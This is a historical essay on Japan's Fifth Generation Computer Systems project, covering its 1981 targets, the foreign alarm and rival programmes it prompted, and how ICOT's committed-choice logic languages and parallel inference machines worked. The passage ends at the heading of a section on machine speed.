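# Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Systems project, 1982–1992: what it promised and what it delivered

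## What the 1981 plan promised and what ICOT took on

The Fifth Generation Computer Systems project (FGCS) was a Japanese national research programme that ran from 1982 to 1992, with follow-on work until 1995. Its planners wanted machines that could draw conclusions from stored facts and rules, and that people without training could use in ordinary language. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) paid for the project. The Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT), newly created in Tokyo, ran it under research director Kazuhiro Fuchi.

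A study committee published the project's best-known promises in 1981, before ICOT existed, and foreign writers then added their own. Anyone judging the project therefore has to decide whose promises to measure it against, and this section starts with the committee's.

The committee belonged to the Japan Information Processing Development Center (JIPDEC), a non-profit body founded in 1967 with support from government and industry. In 1979 JIPDEC gave the committee two years to work out what kinds of computer Japan would want in the 1990s. Tohru Moto-oka, a professor of electrical engineering at the University of Tokyo, chaired it, and MITI's electronics policy division organised the work. The members included professors, engineers from Fujitsu, Hitachi, Toshiba and other manufacturers, and a manager from the Fuji Bank. Fuchi, then at the national Electrotechnical Laboratory, led the sub-committee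 on basic theory, and his laboratory supplied five of the ten members of the central task group. JIPDEC published the findings in English in the fall of 1981 as *Preliminary Report on Study and Research on Fifth-Generation Computers 1979-1980* (1981).

### Why a fifth generation

Japan's computer industry had grown by following others. At a conference, S. Okamatsu, MITI's director of electronics policy, described the ministry's approach up to then as "catch-up," meaning that Japan developed a technology after someone abroad had announced it (JIPDEC, 1982). The United States led in computing. The computer scientist Brian Gaines noted in *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing* (1984) that IBM had in effect defined the early computer generations by releasing new families of machines. Moto-oka's committee wrote that Japan need "no longer" chase the more developed countries and should set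 its own goals.

The committee gave economic reasons for this. Japan produced only about 15% of the energy and 0.3% of the oil it used, so it would have to rely on knowledge for its living. People aged 65 or over would make up 12% of the population by 1990, which meant higher medical costs and fewer workers. A lead in computing would also give the country "bargaining power". Gaines suspected that the plan was also meant to create demand for chips. Chip makers were heading for a surplus that only household buyers could absorb, and households would buy computers only if they were easy enough for anyone to use. The committee did not state this motive, but it would explain why a plan for very fast machines gave so much room to speech and pictures.

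Computer generations were usually counted by component, first vacuum tubes, then transistors, integrated circuits and increasingly dense chips. The committee changed the basis of the count. I. Toda of the telephone company NTT, speaking on the same panel as Okamatsu, pointed out that each new component had replaced the last, while new functions had been added to the existing ones. Computers at first only calculated, then gained memory and programs, then communication, then some perception through sensors. As he understood the project, inference was the next function to add. N. Szyperski, who headed the West German computing research centre GMD, called the name "a very good marketing idea" and said it was open enough to cover anything that might come after the third generation.

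The committee called the new function "knowledge information processing", which roughly meant applied artificial intelligence (AI). It planned three kinds of machine to replace the parts of an ordinary computer: an inference machine for the central processor, a knowledge base machine for the memory and files, and an "intelligent interface" for the input and output channels.

All three would share a language based on logic programming, in which the programmer writes logical statements and the computer runs them by searching for a proof of a query. Prolog, the best-known such language and the committee's starting point, tries alternatives in order and goes back when one fails. For example, if a Prolog program states that Taro is Hana's father and Hana is Ken's mother, and includes a rule defining grandparents, a query for Ken's grandparents will find Taro.

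### The targets

The committee divided the research into 26 themes in seven groups and gave most of them a final target. Many also had an interim target. The table lists the main targets from the 1981 report.

| Area | Interim target | Final target |
|---|---|---|
| Inference speed | None stated | 100 million to 1 billion logical inferences per second (LIPS) |
| Machine translation | 5,000 words, as an aid to translators | 100,000 words, several languages; 90% accuracy, with people handling the other 10%; at most 30% of the cost of human translation |
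| Question answering | 2,000 Japanese words and 1,000 rules, in limited fields | At least 5,000 words and 10,000 rules, in various professional fields |
| Dictation ("phonetic typewriter") | Several hundred to several thousand words, simple sentences | About 10,000 words, with analysis of meaning and correction of errors |
| Spoken conversation | Several thousand words | About 10,000 words, natural conversation |
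| Speaker identification | 50 to 60 people | Several hundred people, within a practical time |
| Picture store | About 10,000 items, at half the final speed | About 100,000 items, retrieved in a tenth of a second on average |
| Knowledge base | 2,000 rules and 1 million data items (about 1 GB) | 20,000 rules and 100 million data items (100 GB) |
| The board game Go | Amateur sub-grade 10 (10 kyu) | Amateur grade 1 (1 dan) |
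| Program synthesis | Small program library; programs for particular fields | Large programs, such as database managers, from specifications |
| Chip architecture | Designs for 1 million transistors per chip | Designs for 10 million transistors per chip |

The committee expected chips to hold the ten million transistors listed in the chip row by around 1990, and the research task was to have designs ready that could use them.

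The speed target is in LIPS. One LIPS is one step of a syllogism per second, such as the step from "all men are mortal" and "Socrates is a man" to "Socrates is mortal". The committee estimated that one step took an ordinary computer 100 to 1,000 machine instructions, and that the machines of the day ran at 10,000 to 100,000 LIPS. That range is roughly consistent with the committee's yardstick elsewhere, a general-purpose computer running 4 million instructions per second, which converts to 4,000 to 40,000 LIPS.

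The target of 100 million to 1 billion inferences per second required machines 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than existing ones. The smaller figure compares the lower end of the target with the fastest existing machines, which ran at 100,000 inferences per second, and the larger compares the upper end with the slowest, which ran at 10,000. In ordinary instructions, the target is 10 billion to 1 trillion per second.

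The committee left out Josephson junctions and gallium arsenide devices, which were expected to switch more than ten times faster than silicon, because another project was already developing them and it doubted that they would be ready in time. It allowed that they might be added later. Most of the speed would therefore have to come from better chips and, above all, parallel processing, meaning many processors working on one problem. The committee specified 100,000 to 1 million LIPS for a personal logic machine. A thousand of those would add up to exactly 100 million to 1 billion LIPS, provided that the work could be divided so that no processor had to wait for another.

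Some of the committee's numbers fit together less well. The committee expected its large machines to use data flow, a design in which each operation starts as soon as its inputs arrive. The final data flow machine was to have 1,000 to 10,000 processors and execute 1 billion to 10 billion instructions per second. By the committee's own conversion, that is only 1 million to 100 million LIPS, which meets the speed target only if every assumption is the most favourable one. I would not make too much of the mismatch in a preliminary report, but it suggests that the committee was setting order-of-magnitude targets without a finished design.

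Some of the targets are also easier to test than others. Vocabularies and rules can be counted, and a Go program can play graded opponents, but "natural conversation" has no such measure. Even for the translation target, it is unclear whether the 90% refers to words, sentences or whole passages, and a system could do well on one and badly on another.

Between the interim and final targets, the translation vocabulary was to grow twentyfold, the number of rules for question answering tenfold, and the data in the knowledge base a hundredfold. The committee set a date for only one interim target, question answering, which it wanted in five years. MITI's timetable, as Okamatsu presented it, allowed three years for basic technology, four for subsystems, and three to combine them into a prototype, which left three years for the last and steepest part of the work.

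The committee treated the figures as provisional. It planned to make them more precise at the start of the middle and final stages, and to amend them if technology elsewhere had changed. It wanted ambitious targets because they would stimulate original research, and wrote that finding a dead end early was as important as success. It also planned to cut the candidate machine designs from six to three, and then to one or two. A missed target is therefore evidence against the 1981 forecast, but weaker evidence that the project broke a commitment.

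### Forecasts without a specification

Besides these specifications, the committee made many looser predictions. It expected fifth generation computers to be in wide use in the 1990s, although its schedule called only for prototypes in 1990. Toda warned that turning basic research into products would take more than ten times the effort of the research itself.

In other passages the committee went further. It foresaw robots in the 1990s with senses and intelligence "approaching those of human beings", working in mines, on farms and in nursing. It saw signs that computers might help to make Japan self-sufficient in food. It also wrote that the machines' intelligence would improve until it came to "approach that of a human being". Gaines quoted the same sentence from the conference volume with "match" in place of "approach", which changes the prediction from nearing human intelligence to reaching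 it. The committee gave none of these statements a test, a research theme of its own or a date more exact than the decade.

The popular computing press credited the project with a goal of 95% accuracy in recognising continuous speech. That figure appears in neither the 1981 report nor JIPDEC's 1982 account of the plan. The committee set vocabulary sizes for speech and asked for output that was easy to understand, but it gave no error rate.

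### The Tokyo conference

The committee presented its plan at an international conference in Tokyo on 19–22 October 1981. Moto-oka gave the keynote and edited the proceedings, *Fifth Generation Computer Systems*, which include the preliminary report. Karatsu, an industrial consultant who had led the sub-committee on applications, spoke on social needs. Fuchi spoke on knowledge information processing, and Hideo Aiso of Keio University on machine architecture. The invited speakers included Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, a leading builder of expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules.

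Okamatsu conceded that visitors who had hoped for a clear definition of a fifth generation computer might feel slightly disappointed. MITI was also still arguing with the Ministry of Finance over the first year's budget. He defended public funding by arguing that the research was risky and slow to bring returns, so private firms would make little progress on their own.

The closing panel discussed the project's scope. P. J. Riganati of the US National Bureau of Standards said that no one could call the project too broad or too narrow without knowing its resources, and suggested that the planners publish a list of what the project was not. J.-L. Lions, president of the French research institute INRIA, thought the planners had not consulted users enough. Toda doubted the plan to start with a general-purpose inference machine. In his experience, starting with a general design was extremely hard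 in a field with so little practical experience, and he preferred to build systems for particular applications first and let a general design emerge.

Moto-oka accepted part of the criticism. He said that a lack of resources had kept the organisers from broadening the project too much, which made it look as if they had ignored applications. He said how to compromise would be a major question from then on. The pressure to narrow the plan was already public six months before the project began.

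### What ICOT kept

The committee had asked for a small central body, neutral between government, industry and the universities, that would direct the project and farm out much of the research. Okamatsu told the conference that MITI was considering a new outside organisation, which became ICOT. The project started in April 1982, and by 1984, according to Gaines, the institute had 40 researchers on loan from industry. ICOT kept the committee's leaders more fully than its targets. Moto-oka chaired ICOT's main committee, and Karatsu, Aiso and Fuchi chaired sub-committees much like the ones they had led before.

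Gaines quoted ICOT's 1983 statement of purpose, which promised "knowledge processing systems" that would draw on chip technology, software engineering, AI and pattern processing. The quoted passage gives no vocabulary size or accuracy figure. Gaines took the nearer-term goals from a 1984 progress report in ICOT's journal. Its first goals were tools: a sequential inference machine running at 30,000 LIPS, due to operate in December 1983, and a parallel machine scheduled for late 1984 and ultimately capable of 1 billion LIPS.

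ICOT kept the top of the committee's speed range as a distant goal but began with a modest 30,000 LIPS. That was within the range the committee had given for existing computers and below the 100,000 LIPS it had specified for its first logic machine. From January 1982, MITI ran a separate supercomputer project for heavy numerical computing, one of the committee's 26 themes. Gaines complained that press coverage often confused it with ICOT's project, which aimed at inference rather than fast arithmetic.

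Two years later, in *Sixth Generation Computing* (1986), Gaines described a much narrower programme than the one announced in Tokyo. He wrote that ICOT had concentrated on fast Prolog machines and relational database machines, and that its activities involved "no direct research" on AI or human-computer interaction. By this account, of the items in the table, ICOT's own work would have covered inference speed and the knowledge base, but not translation, speech, pictures or Go.

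Gaines cited the same 1984 progress report for this remark, so the remark describes only the project's first years. He had also written in 1984 that ICOT kept close links with university projects on AI. The word "direct" limits the remark to the institute's own research, and work elsewhere could still have served the wider plan.

The machine-first programme had a basis in the 1981 plan. The committee had given three reasons why AI had not left the laboratory: researchers were content to solve problems in principle, computers were built for arithmetic and ran AI programs too slowly, and preparing the data took too many people. It judged slow computers the worst problem and wanted a machine suited to AI early in the project so that AI researchers could use it. ICOT's early work followed that order closely. The order was open to question. The same report admitted that machine translation had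 once looked easy and had then proved too difficult, and that language programs still handled only small vocabularies and narrow subjects. A faster machine would let researchers run larger experiments on those problems, but they would still have to work out how to represent what a sentence means.

Other Japanese planners soon proposed to study such questions directly. In January 1983, the government's science and technology administration asked an advisory council for a report on AI. The council's proposal of March 1985, which the Japanese press named the "sixth generation", called for joint research by physiologists, psychologists, linguists, logicians and computer scientists. Its list of unsolved problems included recognising speech from unfamiliar speakers, understanding whole paragraphs and formalising common sense. According to a 1985 background paper that Gaines cited, MITI had agreed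 to fund at least part of the proposed research as an extension of ICOT's work, with $32 million over ten years from mid-1986.

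## The alarm abroad and the programmes it helped to launch

The best-known foreign account of the project is *The Fifth Generation: Artificial Intelligence and Japan's Computer Challenge to the World* (1983). Edward Feigenbaum, one of the invited speakers at the Tokyo conference, wrote it with Pamela McCorduck, a science writer. They forecast far more than ICOT had promised and urged the United States to respond. American and European programmes followed, and many writers have described them as replies to Japan, though the dates only partly support this.

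### What Feigenbaum and McCorduck forecast

Feigenbaum and McCorduck (1984) made an economic case in *The fifth generation*, a magazine version of their book. They argued that the wealth of nations, which had once depended on land, labour and capital, would in future depend on information, knowledge and intelligence. Japan, they wrote, planned to package knowledge and sell it the way other countries sold energy or food. It would also use that knowledge to design and manufacture ordinary goods, and so expected to dominate those markets too. Even partial success would give Japan "a position of distant leadership" in the world's information business, and full success would bring an "unequivocal advantage" over everyone else, perhaps by the mid-1990s.

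Feigenbaum and McCorduck compared AI in the early 1980s with the car in 1890, when craftsmen still built horseless carriages one at a time. They expected Japan to do what Ransom Olds and Henry Ford had done for the car, improving the machine and then mass-producing it. They acknowledged that this would take some major developments. But the comparison only works if most of the inventing was over and the remaining work was engineering and manufacturing, where Japan had an excellent record.

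They made the funding sound more certain than it was. They wrote that the Japanese government had announced about $450 million over ten years, and that industry would match or perhaps double that amount, but MITI had not yet settled even the first year's budget at the time of the announcement.

Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck thought the United States was two to three years ahead but "squandering our lead at the rate of one day per day", as quoted in *The great race*, an August 1983 review in The Christian Science Monitor. The review lists the five options they gave the country: muddle through, form industrial consortia, start a joint venture with the Japanese, concentrate on software, or set up a national laboratory for knowledge technology. They strongly favoured the laboratory. They also made a military case, arguing that intelligent computers would transform weapons and that the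 country could not let the technology slip away to Japan.

Some of Feigenbaum and McCorduck's own reporting gave less cause for alarm. When they visited ICOT in August 1982, the researchers worked at long shared tables and had only a handful of small computers and four terminals linked to a larger machine elsewhere. A minority of the researchers came from companies that expected the project to embarrass Japan. In her memoir, *This Could Be Important*, McCorduck (2019) recalled hearing at Hitachi that MITI had "made them do it" and that the firm would take up AI willingly only when IBM did. The project had seemed "terribly fragile" to her. In the 1984 article, she and Feigenbaum treated such difficulties mainly as obstacles that Fuchi's force of will would overcome.

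### Cooler readings

Several computer scientists expected the machines to work but doubted the project's other promises. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, called parallel machines for logic programming a "straightforward engineering task". But in *The Fifth Generation*, a review named after the book, McCarthy (1983) argued that common-sense reasoning needed scientific discoveries that nobody could schedule. When he asked at ICOT who was working on it, he was told that no one was. He did not think engineers on three-year loan from computer companies were well suited to the problem. If he was right, the comparison with cars failed at its most important point, because the thing to be mass-produced did not exist yet.

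McCarthy also distrusted the idea of one national plan. He warned that the group with the best political skills might get its ideas adopted, and he pointed out that the integrated circuits of the day used an approach the government had declined to support in 1960. He preferred to let researchers propose their own goals and compete for money.

Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT, who had written the early conversation program ELIZA, reviewed the book in The New York Review of Books in October 1983. He expected "some remarkable hardware" from Japan but nothing radically ahead of American designs. He recalled that Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had announced in 1958 that machines could already think, learn and create. Most of his objections were moral. He thought the main use of the technology would be military, and he pointed out that Feigenbaum had co-founded two companies that sold AI software. Weizenbaum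 read the book as asking for a project on the scale of the Moon landing, while McCarthy, who also reviewed it, found it "properly cautious" about what kind of project to start.

Specialists in logic programming also reported on the project. A year before Feigenbaum and McCorduck's book, David H. D. Warren, who had helped to write the first Prolog compiler, discussed the project, its significance and the reactions to it in *A View Of The Fifth Generation and Its Impact* (1982). Ehud Shapiro, whose language Concurrent Prolog influenced ICOT, published a trip report in 1983. According to the report, as Shapiro (1992) later quoted it, the project aimed to build integrated hardware and software for the main applications of the next decade, and to raise Japan's prestige through original research, which would refute the accusation that Japan only exploited foreign knowledge. Feigenbaum and McCorduck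 had noticed the same wish for originality but treated it as part of a contest for economic power, whereas Shapiro described a project that would share its results with researchers abroad.

In *Impacts of Artificial Intelligence*, the British cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (1983) expected solid progress in several areas of AI within ten years, whether or not the Japanese project succeeded. Several countries were already working in each area.

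J. Marshall Unger, a linguist who studied Japanese, offered a different explanation of the project in *The Fifth Generation Fallacy* (1987). Japanese writing mixes thousands of characters with two syllabic scripts, which made it awkward to type and process. Unger argued that Japan hoped AI would overcome this handicap, but that AI would not do so and wider use of the roman alphabet would help more. His theory fits the committee's interest in speech and dictation but explains less about the inference machines, which ICOT built first. By 1987 Japanese offices were buying word processors that turned phonetic typing into characters, so the handicap was already shrinking.

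The alarm nevertheless spread, and McCarthy thought this had much to do with timing. Industrial productivity had stagnated in the West, Japan had taken the lead in cars, and press interest in AI was rising again, as he thought it did about every seven years. Western computer scientists had taken the project "as an occasion for spurring on their colleagues and their governments". They stood to gain because, as Gaines observed, the Japanese announcement gave AI research a status it did not yet have in the West.

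### The order of events

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 1981 | The committee presents its plan in Tokyo; a British government mission attends |
| February 1982 | American computer and chip executives meet to discuss joint research |
| March 1982 | Publishers bid for Feigenbaum and McCorduck's book, still a proposal |
| May 1982 | The European Commission proposes ESPRIT |
| August 1982 | The American firms incorporate MCC; Feigenbaum and McCorduck visit ICOT |
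| Autumn 1982 | The Alvey committee reports in Britain |
| Early 1983 | MCC begins work; ESPRIT starts pilot projects; DARPA begins its new computing programme |
| Spring 1983 | The British government approves the Alvey Programme |
| By July 1983 | *The Fifth Generation* is on sale |
| October 1983 | DARPA issues its Strategic Computing plan |
| February 1984 | European governments approve the main phase of ESPRIT |

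The July date comes from a magazine column, *The Fifth Generation*, in which Thornburg (1983) described the book as a recently published call to arms. To explain the stakes to home computer owners, he noted that an Apple II might manage 100 logical inferences per second, so the Japanese machine would be up to ten million times faster.

The book therefore cannot have started MCC, Alvey or ESPRIT. The Tokyo conference could have, since it came before the first formal step in each case. The timing is less clear for Strategic Computing. Newspapers reported in 1983 that the programme had started earlier that year, but DARPA was still setting its priorities in the summer, when the book was new. McCorduck recalled that the book soon brought Feigenbaum an invitation to testify before Congress. The book may well have made funding easier to get.

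### MCC and the Cyc project

The Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) was a research company owned by competing American firms. William Norris, the head of Control Data, had argued for years that competitors should share research costs, and he called a meeting in February 1982. MCC set up in Austin, Texas, under Bobby Inman, a retired admiral who had run the National Security Agency. Its members, which did not include IBM, together paid roughly $50 million to $75 million a year in the 1980s.

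The fifth generation plan gave Norris a good argument, but MCC's members were more immediately worried about memory chips. Japanese companies were already taking that market after running their own joint research programme in the late 1970s. MCC's first programmes reflected that worry. They covered chip packaging, computer-aided chip design, software engineering and advanced computer architecture. Only the last, a ten-year effort that included AI and parallel processing, looked much like ICOT's work. The industrial consortium, Feigenbaum and McCorduck's second option, was already operating when they published their list. McCarthy welcomed MCC because it brought industry money into basic research, which until then had depended almost entirely on the federal government.

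MCC also took on the problem of common sense, which McCarthy had found nobody studying at ICOT. In 1984 Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand. His team entered everyday facts and rules in a logical language, such as that people who have died do not go shopping, and a program combined them to draw conclusions that nobody had typed in. Lenat hoped that Cyc would eventually know enough to learn the rest by reading. In 1986 he estimated that the job would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years.

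The team wrote far more rules than Lenat had estimated, but Cyc did not reach the point of educating itself. It left MCC in the mid-1990s to become a separate company, Cycorp. MCC gave its members design tools and packaging methods but struggled to hold their interest in long-term work, and its board voted to dissolve it in 2000. Cyc is still useful evidence about the Japanese plan, because the 20,000 rules that the 1981 committee wanted in its final knowledge base were less than a tenth of Lenat's estimate for common sense, which was itself too low.

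### Strategic Computing

The largest American response came from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency. Its plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), put the cost of the first five years at about $600 million. DARPA planned to spend $295 million in the first three years and left the budget for the last two open until it could judge progress. The agency spent an extra $1 billion between 1983 and 1993, according to Roland and Shiman's history, also titled *Strategic Computing* (2002).

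DARPA promised computers that could see, understand speech and reason, and argued for them on military grounds. In one of its examples, from a recent conflict, enemy aircraft approached in groups of four and then split up in four directions, and a radar's computer followed the middle of the group until it had lost them all. Programmers at home needed several days to write a fix and get it to the field. DARPA wanted machines that could adapt to such surprises on their own.

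The executive summary never mentions Japan, but the subtitle, *New-Generation Computing Technology*, is almost the same as ICOT's full name. The planned speed of ten billion instructions per second also equals the bottom of the Japanese committee's range when that range is converted into ordinary instructions.

Roland gave several reasons for the programme: better chips and parallel designs had made it look feasible, President Reagan was expanding the defence budget, and the Falklands War had shown what "smart" weapons could do to a major industrial power. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, supplied the technical vision. The agency's director, Robert Cooper, tied it to the military build-up and to worries in Congress about Japan. On this account, concern about Japan did more to win support for the programme than to shape its design.

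Cooper also wanted applications that the armed services would care about. Clinton Kelly, an engineer, helped to choose three that matched the capabilities Kahn's research seemed likely to produce, according to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*. They were an autonomous land vehicle for the Army, a pilot's aid for the Air Force and battle management software for the Navy, according to *Computer technology*, a review of Roland's history in Issues in Science and Technology.

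The Autonomous Land Vehicle was an eight-wheeled robot, twelve feet tall, that had to drive itself through the hills outside Denver. In *Three Anecdotes from the DARPA Autonomous Land Vehicle Project*, Dan Shapiro recalled joining at the last minute to improve his company's proposal, which spent 300 pages on the problem, the company and the management plan but left out the technical approach. The vehicle did manage to follow roads, and in 1987 it crossed more than 600 metres of rough country at about 3 km/h. The crossing was new, but the speed was much too low for a battlefield, and DARPA ended the project around the end of the 1980s. Later driverless vehicles built on its combination of cameras and laser scanners.

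The Pilot's Associate was a set of expert systems meant to monitor the aircraft and its surroundings, revise the flight plan and advise the pilot. Contractors demonstrated it in simulators, but it did not enter service in fighters.

Battle management came closest to practical use. The Navy installed a prototype at its Pacific Fleet headquarters in Hawaii to track the readiness of ships and suggest replacements when one became unavailable. A later planning program, DART, scheduled transport for the Gulf War of 1990–91. DARPA officials said that DART had repaid the agency's whole investment in AI. They had an interest in defending that spending, but military planners did use the program.

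Roland concluded that DARPA's programme as a whole never achieved the machine intelligence it had promised. Its managers dropped the weak parts and carried on with the strong ones, chiefly parallel computers, under the name "high performance computing". The review *ARPA and SCI* judged many of the goals premature. DARPA had used different programming languages from ICOT, funded many competing groups and tied the work to specific users, but it still fell short on general intelligence. ICOT's choice of Prolog therefore cannot be the main reason machines of the period failed to reason and converse as forecast.

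### Alvey and ESPRIT

Britain's response was the most clearly linked to the Japanese project. Japan had invited Britain to take part, and in October 1981 the Department of Industry sent academics, civil servants and business people to the Tokyo conference to explore the idea. ICL, the main British computer maker, was then negotiating with Fujitsu to secure its survival. The mission concluded that cooperation would work only in narrow areas that individual companies agreed on, and that Britain would do better to imitate the Japanese approach than to join the project.

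A committee under John Alvey, a technology director at British Telecom, then drew up a plan for advanced chips, software engineering, knowledge-based systems and better ways for people to use computers. The government approved £350 million over five years, £200 million of it public money, and the research ran from 1984 to 1990. Japan's project prompted the programme and served as its model, but the underlying reason for it was the decline of British computing. AI researchers had their own reason to welcome the money, because a critical government-commissioned report in 1973 had cost the field much of its funding.

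The Alvey Programme got universities and companies to work together, as its official evaluators found, but it did little for the industry's market position. In 1990, the year the programme ended, Fujitsu bought 80% of ICL.

The European Strategic Programme for Research in Information Technology (ESPRIT) owed less to the conference. Étienne Davignon, the European commissioner for industry, had started talks with Europe's twelve largest electronics firms before it took place, though the Japanese plan strengthened his case. The firms were losing ground to American as well as Japanese companies, and each sold mainly in its home country. The first phase, from 1984 to 1988, had a budget of 1.5 billion European currency units (the forerunner of the euro), half from the European Community and half from the participants. Later phases ran until 1998.

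ESPRIT promised a competitive European industry within ten years. It paid for work on chips, software, office systems and factory automation as well as advanced information processing, and every project had to include companies from at least two member states. One group designed a parallel machine for declarative languages, which include Prolog, and ICL turned the result into a commercial database server. The participating companies learned to cooperate and to agree on technical standards, but the industry as a whole continued to fall behind its competitors.

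### How the forecast turned out

Feigenbaum and McCorduck were right to take the project seriously when many Americans did not. MITI funded the project for the full ten years, and ICOT did original work on parallel machines at a time when foreigners often dismissed Japanese engineers as copiers. McCorduck, summarising an evaluation that Feigenbaum later co-wrote, also credited ICOT with drawing some of Japan's best young researchers into AI and computer architecture.

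They were wrong about what would follow, and by the mid-1990s Japan had no unequivocal advantage. By McCorduck's own later account, the project dropped its goals for natural language, failed to produce the applications it had hoped for, and did little to advance knowledge-based systems.

Feigenbaum and McCorduck were wrong partly because they treated a ministry's plan as the will of a nation, although they had met companies that did not want to take part. They also saw the project through Feigenbaum's field, expert systems. In 2019 McCorduck still wrote that the Japanese had based their system on his principle that intelligence comes from specific knowledge and not just from reasoning power. Yet the 1981 committee's first concern had been that computers were too slow, and ICOT began by building machines that reasoned faster. Anyone who expected a national effort in expert systems would have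 overestimated how soon useful applications would appear.

Japanese companies did take business from Western ones in these years, through memory chips and conventional computers. Fujitsu's purchase of ICL was the kind of outcome the alarmists feared, but inference machines played no part in it. McCarthy's 1983 forecast has held up better than theirs. He had visited the same institute and distinguished what its engineers could build from what someone would first have to discover.

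## How the inference machines worked and how fast they ran

Kazuhiro Fuchi wanted to use a single notation, logic, at every layer of the new computers, from the processors to the applications. Over ten years ICOT's researchers built a family of parallel machines on that plan and wrote the operating system in a logic language. But to make the machines work in parallel, they gave up Prolog's automatic search, which had been one of the original attractions of logic.

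### Why logic, and why not Lisp

ICOT's *Aim of the Project*, written for its 1992 demonstrations, called logical inference over stored knowledge the "kernel function" of future computing and named logic programming as the language for it. Logic appealed because it could join fields that had developed separately. The statement "Bob is Tom's child" can be both a row in a database table and a line of a Prolog program. A rule can describe what a program should do and also run as the program. Since a logical statement does not fix the order in which to check its conditions, a parallel machine can in principle check several at once. In *Logic Programming in the Fifth Generation* (1984), Robert Kowalski, a founder of logic programming at Imperial College London, welcomed ICOT's choice for these reasons.

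Lisp, the usual language of American AI, offered no such link. A Lisp program is a set of procedures that work on lists, and the programmer decides what happens in what order. Lisp programmers often wrote inference systems, but they had to supply the search and pattern matching that were built into Prolog. The wish for original research probably also counted against Lisp, because American laboratories already led in Lisp research.

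ICOT started with Prolog on a single processor. The Personal Sequential Inference machine (PSI) ran KL0, a version of Prolog, directly on its hardware, and its programmers worked in ESP, which added object-oriented features. About 40 people worked on its operating system, which had more than 200,000 lines of ESP. Mitsubishi Electric turned the PSI into a commercial AI workstation in 1986, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum's *【Mitsubishi Electric】 MELCOM PSI*. ICOT mainly needed the PSI to write software while it worked out how to run logic programs in parallel.

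### Committed choice

Suppose that Tom's children are Bob and Liz, and that only Liz is a doctor. A Prolog program for this, with a query asking for a child of Tom who is a doctor, looks like this:

```
child(tom, bob).
child(tom, liz).
doctor(liz).

?- child(tom, X), doctor(X).
```

Prolog takes the first fact that matches and sets X to Bob. It finds nothing to show that Bob is a doctor, so it goes back, erases the value of X and takes the second fact. X is now Liz, Liz is a doctor, and Prolog answers "Liz".

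Going back to an earlier choice is easy on one processor, which keeps a record of its choices. It is much harder when one processor looks for children, a second checks for doctors and a third has already started to use the answer "Bob". If the first processor goes back and tries a different child, the others have to undo everything they have done with "Bob". Some actions, such as printing a page, cannot be undone, which is a problem for an operating system.

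Committed-choice languages avoid the problem by never going back. Each clause has a guard, a test that comes before a vertical bar. The machine picks a clause whose guard succeeds and discards the alternatives for good. The two facts about Tom's children become:

```
child(tom, X) :- true | X = bob.
child(tom, X) :- true | X = liz.
```

Both guards succeed trivially, so the machine may pick either clause. If it picks the clause for Bob, X is permanently bound to Bob, so the doctor test fails and so does the whole query. Failure therefore doesn't show that there is no answer, as it would in Prolog, where the program would have tried every child of Tom before failing.

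In return, the search for a child and the test for a doctor can run as two processes at the same time. The doctor process waits until X has a value and can then use it safely, because no other process can change it. If X is a list that one process fills in piece by piece, it serves as a message channel to the other. Foster and Gregory (1987), in *Parallel Logic Programming Languages*, called this the process interpretation of a clause, in which a goal becomes a network of communicating processes. In the older interpretations, a clause is a statement about what is true or a procedure for proving it.

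A programmer can still find Liz but now has to write the search, for example with one process that lists all of Tom's children and another that passes on only the doctors. A guard that tested whether Bob is a doctor would also work, but ICOT's final language allowed only simple built-in tests in guards, which kept the guards fast.

### From Concurrent Prolog to KL1

Keith Clark and Steve Gregory of Imperial College brought committed choice into logic programming. Clark (1992), in *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, recalled that an earlier language, IC-Prolog, could imitate parallel processes on one processor, but that he could not see how to run it efficiently on several. In 1980 he and Gregory borrowed the guard from CSP, Tony Hoare's notation for communicating processes. Ehud Shapiro's Concurrent Prolog extended their design. Clark, Gregory and Shapiro all visited ICOT in 1983. Clark believed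 they had helped persuade Koichi Furukawa, a leading researcher there who had been considering such a language since before the project began.

Shapiro left out backtracking because it was so hard to combine with concurrency, according to *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (Körner, Leuschel and colleagues, 2022). In Concurrent Prolog, the programmer marked the variables for which a process had to wait. In 1985 Kazunori Ueda replaced the marks with a single rule in a language called Guarded Horn Clauses (GHC): until the machine commits to a clause, the clause may read the caller's variables but not set them. If the clause needs a value that is not there yet, it waits, which is why the doctor process in the example waits for X.

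KL1, the language of ICOT's final systems, added practical features to a simplified GHC. One let a program start, stop and monitor a group of processes, as an operating system must. Programmers could also choose which processor did a piece of work without changing what the program meant, so they could rearrange the load without introducing logical errors. Körner and colleagues noted that the word "kernel" in KL1's full name, Kernel Language 1, reflected a hope of restoring Prolog's search later, but KL1 stayed much the same until the project ended.

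### Five machines

ICOT first tried KL1 on the Multi-PSI, a network of PSI processors. It then developed five models of Parallel Inference Machine (PIM) to compare designs, with Fujitsu, Mitsubishi Electric, Hitachi, Toshiba and Oki building one each. The table gives their main specifications from *Outline of 5 modules of PIM*. The cycle times of PIM/p, PIM/c and PIM/i are design figures.

| Model | Maximum processors | Arrangement | Cycle time (nanoseconds) |
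|---|---|---|---|
| PIM/p | 512 | 64 clusters of 8, joined by a hypercube network | 60 |
| PIM/m | 256 | Separate processors in a two-dimensional mesh | 65 |
| PIM/c | 256 | 32 clusters of 8, joined by a crossbar switch | 50 |
| PIM/k | 16 | One cluster with two levels of cache | 100 |
| PIM/i | 16 | 2 clusters of 8 | 100 |

Processors within a cluster shared memory, so they could exchange data quickly. Processors in different clusters, and all processors in PIM/m, had to send each other messages. At their maximum sizes, the machines had 1,056 processors in total, close to the thousand that the 1981 plan implied, but these were spread over five machines with different designs.

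The processors had special support for logic programs. Each word in memory carried a tag that showed, for example, whether it held a number, a list or a variable with no value yet, and the hardware could check the tag directly. A compiler translated KL1 into an intermediate language that ICOT implemented on all five models, so the same programs and the same operating system, PIMOS, ran on each.

### How fast they ran

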